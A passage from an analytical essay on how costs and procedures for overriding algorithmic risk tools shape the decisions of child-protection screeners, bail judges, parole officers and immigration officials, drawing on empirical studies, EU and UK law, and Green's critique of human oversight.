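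The 140 changed files can also affect decisions after the month is over. If Ruth overrides openly, the uncle stays on the referral and her reason is recorded with it. If she deletes him and he does live there, the next screener may see a score that is too low, and the county will be using a false record if it later fits a model to these files.

### Completing the tool after deciding

Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) did ethnographic research in the child-protection department of Queensland, Australia, where staff used four decision tools when taking and investigating reports. Staff didn't use the tools as the designers had intended. Gillingham (2014) reports on one of the four, which rated the risk to a family's children. Practitioners didn't use it to help them decide and regarded it as "just another form to fill in", so the tool failed to direct services to the children who most needed them.

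A worker who has already made up her mind can answer the tool's questions to get the result she wants. The records will then show almost perfect adherence, even though the tool did not influence her decision.

An auditor can compare when the worker completed the tool with when she first acted on the decision, such as by booking a visit. Completing the tool after that step suggests that the result didn't guide the decision, but not that the answers are false. A busy worker may have considered every question during the visit and typed the answers that evening. To find out whether workers adjusted their answers to get the result they wanted, the auditor would have to rescore a sample of cases.

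### Stock reasons, side notes and delay

If Ruth does open the override form, she can pick "family already receiving support" from the list and paste in last week's paragraph. The county still records an override, but the form takes her one minute instead of ten. An auditor would see the same few reasons and phrases repeated. Repetition alone proves little, because many families do already receive support. It would be better to check whether the reason is true of the calls Ruth closed, and whether it is true just as often of the calls she investigated. If it is equally common in both groups, it doesn't explain why she closed some calls and investigated others.

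Virginia's officers can also leave the recommendation unchanged and describe "mitigating/aggravating" circumstances to the court, which Riley identifies as a way around the 15% limit. The officer's adherence stays high, and the judge may depart from the recommendation in her place. An auditor could take cases with the same recommendation and compare judges' decisions in those that have a note and those that don't. A difference wouldn't show that officers were evading the limit, since the notes may contain facts that any judge would want. Unlike a changed answer, a note also lets the judge read the officer's reasoning.

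Delay is harder to recognise. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) summarises fieldwork by the sociologists Sarah Brayne, who studied Los Angeles police officers, and Angèle Christin, who studied prosecutors and judges. The police and the legal officials both felt that predictive tools could be used to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. They responded with foot-dragging and "data obfuscation", which means manipulating a system's data to make it useless.

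Ruth could delay the decision by leaving the call open until a more easygoing supervisor comes on shift. Until then, the county would see no override, only a call open longer than usual. An auditor could compare how long calls stay open on either side of the cut-off. Ruth may have good reason to wait for a fact, so the auditor should also check whether anyone tried to get it.

An official can also prevent the score from being produced. In Virginia, a defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score. Pretrial officers in one area suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined interviews, to avoid the work of arranging them. An official who expected an unwelcome recommendation could do the same. This may hurt the defendant, because some judges take a missing score as a sign that he refused to cooperate. An auditor could decide where to investigate by looking for large differences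 in the share of missing scores between jails or shifts.

### Scores that trigger no recommendation

Officials who can freely ignore a score have no need to disguise their disagreement with it. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts have had a tool that scores many convicted defendants from 0 to 18 before sentencing. The judge doesn't see the number. The screen shows "Additional Information" for low and high scores and "NA" for scores in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to seek more facts, usually by ordering a report on the defendant from the probation department.

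Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". Only 17% of the judges she approached took part, and she thinks they probably knew more about such tools than most judges, so their reaction is unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with risk scores. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. Pruss blames differing county habits about ordering reports, changes that the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of criticism, and poor communication with judges. Following the recommendation was also the more burdensome choice in this case, because ordering a report makes work for probation officers and can keep a defendant in jail for longer.

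A count of overrides leaves out both the "NA" cases and the middling scores that staff in Douglas County mostly disregarded. An auditor could instead compare how often judges in the same county order reports when the screen shows "Additional Information" and when it shows "NA". If the rates are the same for otherwise similar defendants, the judges are probably ignoring the tool.

### When the agency changes the tool

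An agency can also raise adherence by moving the recommendations towards what officials already do. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules of ICE's detention tool through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. When ICE introduced the tool, it told supervisors that they could override it to follow existing local policy on detention and bond. It later changed the points for certain offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so some characteristics previously counted as low risk became moderate risk. Evans and Koulish report that these changes reduced the rate of overrides. For moderate-risk cases, the tool came to display "supervisor to determine", so there was no recommendation to override.

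*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo) found that larger gaps between officers' dissent rates in low-risk and high-risk cases led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. An earlier draft with the same title (Koulish 2019) drew on 1.4 million detention cases from 2012 to 2016. *Punishing With Impunity* (Koulish and Evans 2021) reports that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people over time, and that ICE ended up detaining nearly every migrant without bond.

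An agency should revise its tool if overrides reveal something that the tool has missed. In ICE's case, many of the overrides reflected local detention customs that predated the tool, so they were poor evidence that it had underestimated anyone's risk. An auditor could check whether officers had changed their behaviour by applying the original scoring rules to later cases. If adherence to the original recommendations had stayed the same while recorded adherence rose, the rise came from changes to the tool rather than to officers' behaviour.

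## Which overrides to deter, and how high to set the cost

ICE officers often overrode their tool to follow local custom, while Ruth would override hers because a grandmother has moved in. An agency would like to deter overrides based on custom and keep those based on new facts, but a ten-minute form puts the same burden on both.

Suppose Ruth and the tool disagree about 100 calls. She is confident in 40 of them and right in 32 of those (80%). She is unsure in the other 60 and right in 24 (40%). With no form, she overrides every time and 56 decisions are right. A form just long enough to deter her when she is unsure raises the total to 68, because the tool is right in 36 of the 60 calls she now leaves to it. A form so long that she never overrides lowers the total to 44.

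The answer changes if her confidence means nothing and she is right only 40% of the time in all 100 calls.

| Cost of overriding | Right decisions if confident overrides are right 80% of the time | Right decisions if confident overrides are right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56 | 40 |
| Moderate: stops only the unsure overrides | 68 | 52 |
| Prohibitive: stops every override | 44 | 60 |

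The best cost therefore depends on whether officials are right more often when they are more confident. The average quality of overrides is a poor guide to setting it. In the middle column, when overriding is free, Ruth is right in 56% of her overrides and the tool in 44%, yet the county would still gain by stopping 60 of those overrides. The county needs to know how often she is right in the overrides that a longer form would deter.

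These totals treat both mistakes as equally bad. If a needless investigation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed child in danger as a loss of 3, the best cost of overriding also depends on what the tool recommends. At the same 80% and 40% accuracy rates, a tool that recommends "investigate" in all 100 calls leads to a total loss of 132 with no form, 48 with the moderate form and 56 with the prohibitive one. If it recommends "close" in all of them, the losses are 44, 80 and 168. In that case even Ruth's unsure overrides are worth keeping, because they lead to 36 needless investigations, a loss of 36, but prevent 24 missed children, a loss of 72. On these figures, a county should make it easy to override "close", as Allegheny did before it added its low-risk default.

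The official in McLaughlin and Spiess's model would never make the 60 bad overrides, because she shares the agency's goals and judges her evidence correctly. A cost can help only if officials misjudge their evidence or want something the agency doesn't.

### Overrides by bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They could override for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where the algorithm recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

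A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers do, and that preference doesn't show how skilled she is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who only preferred a different cut-off would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. A judge who made exceptions to the algorithm's ranking would have a lower rate if she chose them well and a higher rate if she chose them badly.

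Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers couldn't leave them out, because judges may have had good reasons to detain them. But the court's rota assigned similar defendants to different judges more or less at random, so a judge who releases nearly everyone below a given score shows how such defendants behave in general. Where no judge released nearly everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would have released.

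By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the uncertainty range for that estimate is wide, from about 41% to 97%.

Extrapolating beyond the data is risky, so Angelova and colleagues also stopped at the most lenient judge and assumed first that none of the defendants she detained would have committed misconduct if released, then that all of them would have. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, so it is less likely that the judges were simply concentrating on serious crime.

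The paper claims that releasing every defendant would have produced a lower misconduct rate than the 15.9% seen among the people judges released. The total amount of misconduct would still have been higher, because judges released only 83% of defendants. Their decisions led to about 132 cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants, compared with 147 if they had released everyone.

The finding also concerns overrides that cost the judge little. Discretion did harm on average in that city, but a moderate cost would have deterred only some overrides, and the study doesn't measure how sure the judges were of each one. The remaining overrides might have been much better than the average, as in the middle column of the table, or no better.

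### Evidence from hiring, parole and an experiment

Employers have a similar problem with missing outcomes, because they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to overrule the test more often than others ended up with worse workers. If they had overruled it because they knew more, their workers should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test out of bias or error. Some may only appear to have overruled it, since a manager also ends up with a lower-scoring worker when a higher-scoring applicant turns the job down.

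For the bail judges, by contrast, the number of overrides didn't predict performance. A limit on overrides, like Virginia's 15%, might therefore work reasonably well for hiring managers, but it would restrain the best bail judges about as much as the worst.

In Georgia, a tool scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialized supervision. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people released from 2013 to 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff between levels. Officers chose a higher level than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and a lower level for 941. The data include everyone's later arrests, but only under the supervision each person received.

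When officers raised the level, new arrests within three years were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less common than when they followed the tool, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. Lowering the level had no significant effect. With the fullest adjustment, the range for the effect of lowering it is from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 1, so a large increase in reoffending is unlikely.

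We would expect this pattern if officers knew who needed closer supervision. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone near a boundary, in which case officers could have done as well by picking names at random. The people they picked were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drugs and property crime but more for violence, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again even without closer supervision.

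Assamidanov and Powell accept that officers don't override at random. They argue that officers raise the level for riskier people, so the true benefit is probably larger than the estimate. That doesn't follow if the officers were worried about how serious a new crime would be and not how likely. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimate from 8.0 points to 6.0, which suggests that differences between the groups explain part of it. (Powell worked for the Georgia department whose officers made the decisions.)

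An experiment can avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the researchers know every right answer. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe how 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict other people's maths test results. Each student could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, which were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

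When students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model over the person. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the advice, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and their corrections to large errors tended to be smaller. They faced no penalty for overriding, so a deviation cost can't explain this. But the students had no way to learn more, as Ruth did by phoning the school, so the experiment is a better guide to overrides based on a hunch than to those based on new facts.

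Students who could adjust the advice also reported more confidence in their predictions, which is a reason for counties to be cautious about using confidence to tell good overrides from bad. However, comparing two groups of students doesn't show whether each student was more accurate when she was more confident. A county could test whether this is true of its own screeners by asking how sure they are before they see the recommendation, and later comparing their answers with independent reviewers' judgments of the same calls.

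Like other people, officials find it hard to improve on an algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. The combination did best in only 16 of them.

### When the official's goals differ from the agency's

A deviation cost can also improve decisions when an official weighs the two mistakes differently from her agency. McLaughlin and Spiess mention this briefly, and their formulas show how it works.

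Suppose Ruth has seen what a stranger's visit does to a family, and counts a needless investigation as a loss of 2, while the county counts it as 1. Both count a missed child as a loss of 3. Ruth therefore closes calls with a danger of up to 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40, while the county's threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A blame cost of 3 would lower Ruth's threshold to the county's, since 2/(2 + 3 + 3) is 0.25. A fixed cost of 0.75 would do the same, since (2 − 0.75)/5 is 0.25.

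The same rules would worsen the decisions of a colleague who already agrees with the county. The blame cost would lower her threshold from 0.25 to 0.143, and the fixed cost would lower it to 0.063. A third screener might be more cautious than the county. If she counts a missed child as a loss of 9, her threshold is 0.10, and any cost for overriding "investigate" would push it further below the county's 0.25. She would need a cost for overriding "close" instead, and a fixed cost of 1.5 would raise her threshold to 0.25.

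Before setting a cost for this purpose, an agency should therefore find out which way its officials lean and whether they all lean that way. The bail judges leaned in different directions, with release rates from just above 70% to over 95%, even though the court assigned them similar defendants. A cost attached only to overriding "detain" would have led the lenient judges to release fewer defendants, but it would also have made the strict judges stricter.

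If officials do lean the same way, blame has one advantage over paperwork because it doesn't weaken their reason to make a conclusive check.

An agency should also ask whether following the recommendation serves its goals any better than relying on the official's judgment. Allegheny's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, so a screener who closes a high-scoring call because an investigation wouldn't help may serve the county's goals better than one who follows the recommendation.

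### Reasons for every decision, or a sample

The complaint about IPIC concerns a form that officials must fill in only when they reject a recommendation. An agency could require reasons for acceptances too, but an office that makes 80 decisions a day and spends ten minutes explaining each would use more than 13 hours of staff time daily.

Requiring reasons for following the tool as well as for overriding it also gives up any benefit of deterring overrides. In the example with 100 calls, Ruth would go back to overriding when she is unsure, and the county would lose the 12 right decisions it had gained from the moderate form, unless writing out her reasons made her reconsider. The rule suits an office where the overrides that would otherwise be deterred are at least as good as the tool's recommendations.

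Reviewing a random sample of all decisions, instead of every override, lowers the deviation cost. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions a month and 150 are overrides. A supervisor who reviews only overrides does 150 reviews. If she reviews a random 15% of all decisions, she still does 150 reviews, but they cover about 22 overrides and 128 acceptances. Ruth then faces the same chance of a review whichever way she decides. The reviewer should form a view before seeing the recommendation, or she may question overrides more sharply and restore the deviation cost.

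The county could also use the sample to estimate how often staff accept bad recommendations, which it can't learn from overrides alone. But 22 overrides a month are too few for the county to learn much about any one screener.

### Different costs for different officials and cases

Since a tenth of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues argue that the same oversight policy may not be right for everyone. An obvious response is to let skilled officials override freely and make overriding harder for the rest.

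Judges' skill does seem to last. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the correlation between judges' performance in the two halves was 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But even with thousands of cases a year, they considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but it would be unfair to make officials fill in longer forms because of a past job. Judges could also object that basing their discretion on past results interferes with their independence.

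Varying the cost by case is easier to defend. A county might waive the form when Ruth cites a fact that the model doesn't use, and require it when she only disagrees about the weight of an old report. This would protect the override based on the grandmother's move and discourage overrides that count the old report twice.

The bail study suggests that such a rule would address only a small part of the problem. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and their predictable use of facts that the algorithm already had explained only about 0.7 points of this. Most of the gap seems to have come from how they used other information. They were much more reluctant than the stronger judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people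 whose files noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

The algorithm doesn't use an out-of-state address as an input, and anyone can check and document one. An exemption for documented new facts would therefore allow some of the worst overrides. The county would have to limit the exemption to a list of facts it has found to be informative, and update the list as it learned more.

### Feedback on past overrides

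Officials might need less deterrence if they knew how their earlier overrides had turned out, and the bail study gives some reason to hope they could learn to override better. In a survey about setting money bail, the stronger judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm deserve attention.

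Case-by-case feedback could make officials' decisions worse, because they may draw the wrong lesson from one vivid failure. After weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases. These cases provided almost no information about the other defendants, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested.

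Case-by-case feedback is also one-sided, because a judge sees when people she released fail but not when people she detained would have behaved well. Averages over many cases are better, and they can include estimates of how detained people would have behaved if released, which the random rota makes possible.

Results take time to collect, however. If Ruth makes 50 overrides a year and 60% are right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a year's results aren't enough to show whether she does better than chance. A county could pool the overrides of all its screeners and report how often each reason, such as "a relative has moved in" or "the caller seemed spiteful", turned out to be a good ground for closing a call. It should report in the same way on recommendations that staff followed, so that feedback doesn't become another penalty for disagreeing.

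### Withholding the recommendation

An agency can also remove the deviation cost from some cases by making no recommendation in them. McLaughlin and Spiess give the algorithm a third, neutral output that carries no cost. They prove that some rule with three outputs does at least as well as both the official alone and the algorithm alone. A rule that is always neutral leads to the same decisions the official would make unaided. A rule that always recommends the algorithm's own best decision does at least as well as the algorithm alone, because an official with the right goals and beliefs overrides only when she expects to improve on it. The designer can choose the better of these two rules, or another rule if it outperforms both.

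In the example with two hidden numbers, the best three-way rule without a deviation cost stays neutral for the middle third of the machine's numbers. With losses of 1 and 3, this cuts the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.125. If overriding "safe" carries an unlimited blame cost, the best rule with two outputs has an expected loss of 0.214, and the best rule with three has a loss of 0.136. The neutral output therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.078 when officials fear blame and by 0.0625 when they don't. Most of its value comes from the information that the machine's number is in the middle, and a smaller part comes from the official's freedom to use her own information.

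When overriding a recommendation is costly, the best rule also recommends the safe action less often, for the top 27% of the machine's numbers instead of the top third. McLaughlin and Spiess show more generally that, for small deviation costs and under some technical assumptions, the agency should give a recommendation less often if officials follow it too readily.

Officials may read a recommendation into a score they see on the screen, so the agency would have to hide middling scores altogether. Hiding a score only removes information, so it can't improve the decisions of an official who faces no deviation cost. It helps only if the distortion from that cost is worse than the loss of information.

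Withholding a recommendation suits cases in which the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, but the official may be unsure in different cases. In the 60 calls that leave Ruth unsure, the tool is right 60% of the time. If it gave no recommendation in those calls, she would decide alone and be right in 40% of them. To address this, McLaughlin and Spiess's later paper proposes tailoring recommendations to the mistakes people make without assistance. The method assumes that people are more likely to comply in cases they would otherwise get wrong. It also requires records of decisions made without a recommendation, which an agency should collect before it starts using its tool.

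Officials may not welcome having some recommendations withheld, since Allegheny's staff already complained about middling scores. The later paper also cites Noti and Chen, who found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did get. That added reliance would be useful if the remaining recommendations were very accurate, but harmful if a database fault had produced them.

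### What oversight law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide in any situation to disregard or override it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

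These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers systems that the Act lists by their use, including many in policing and migration, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. The duties may never apply to some of the simplest tools, because the Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

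Article 14 guarantees that an official can override, but it doesn't limit how difficult an override may be. Ruth can still disregard the output if doing so takes ten minutes and an argument. Awareness of automation bias won't help her if she already thinks the output is wrong and follows it to avoid the form. The requirements for "effective" oversight and for authority and support give a regulator a stronger basis for objecting to difficult overrides. It could argue that an official whose supervisor refuses every request has no real authority, or that one who has two minutes per case and a ten-minute form to fill in lacks support. It is unclear whether courts will read the Act that way.

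The Act has one rule that requires extra work to follow the machine rather than to override it. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a face picked out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Rejecting a match does not require a second person. The drafters evidently thought a false match was more dangerous than a wrongly rejected one. But the rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, and officials use such systems most in those areas.

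Data protection law is concerned instead with whether a human took part at all. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". European regulators had already said in guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

This standard easily excludes an official who clicks "accept" without looking. It is harder to apply to one who studies the file, concludes that the tool is wrong and accepts anyway because rejecting takes too long. Her judgement does not affect the outcome, but a regulator who asked only about training and authority would probably approve the arrangement. A regulator who had the agency waive the form required for rejections in a random half of cases might find that the form had determined the outcome of many cases that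 an official appeared to decide.

The EU's Court of Justice took a step towards this view in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a public agency that deters overrides increases the chance that a court will treat the score as the decision. The judgment doesn't bind British courts.

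### Green's objection and some replies

Green thinks that rules like these are mistaken in principle. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion to disagree, and some require "meaningful" human input. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions if there is meaningful human review. Green observes that the policies rarely cite evidence that such review works, and that when policymakers do cite research on how people use algorithms, it mostly makes them worry about over-reliance.

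Because he doubts that people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors, he also objects that the rules let the agency and the vendor blame the person who was supposed to catch them. Deviation costs strengthen this objection. If Ruth follows a bad recommendation, the county can say that she was free to reject it, even though the county wrote the form that discouraged her from doing so.

Some people do catch an algorithm's errors. Allegheny's staff corrected many wrongly low scores, and a tenth of the bail judges beat their algorithm. These cases don't refute Green's claim, which is about what people can do reliably, but they suggest that conditions matter. The Allegheny staff could see the underlying records and needed no special approval to investigate. If failures of oversight come partly from forms and refusals, an agency can fix some of them without giving up the tool.

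The bail study supports Green's doubt about human overseers, but it also poses a problem for him because the judges did worse than the algorithm. Someone who cared only about predicting misconduct would conclude that the city should automate the decision. Green rejects that conclusion because he thinks governments owe people decisions that respond to their individual circumstances. This is a reason to keep a human even if decisions are somewhat less accurate, and it weakens the case for judging oversight by accuracy alone.

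Besides catching errors, a named official may serve to hear objections, explain decisions and answer for them. Ruth serves those purposes only if she can act on what she hears. A parent who persuades her that the tool is wrong gains nothing if she still follows its recommendation to save ten minutes.

Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. But the best evidence comes from tools already in use, as with the fault in Allegheny. A limited randomized trial like Douglas County's could supply evidence earlier, if the agency tested the override procedure along with the score. Officials who catch errors in a pilot where overriding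 takes one click may let the same errors pass once the agency adds a form.
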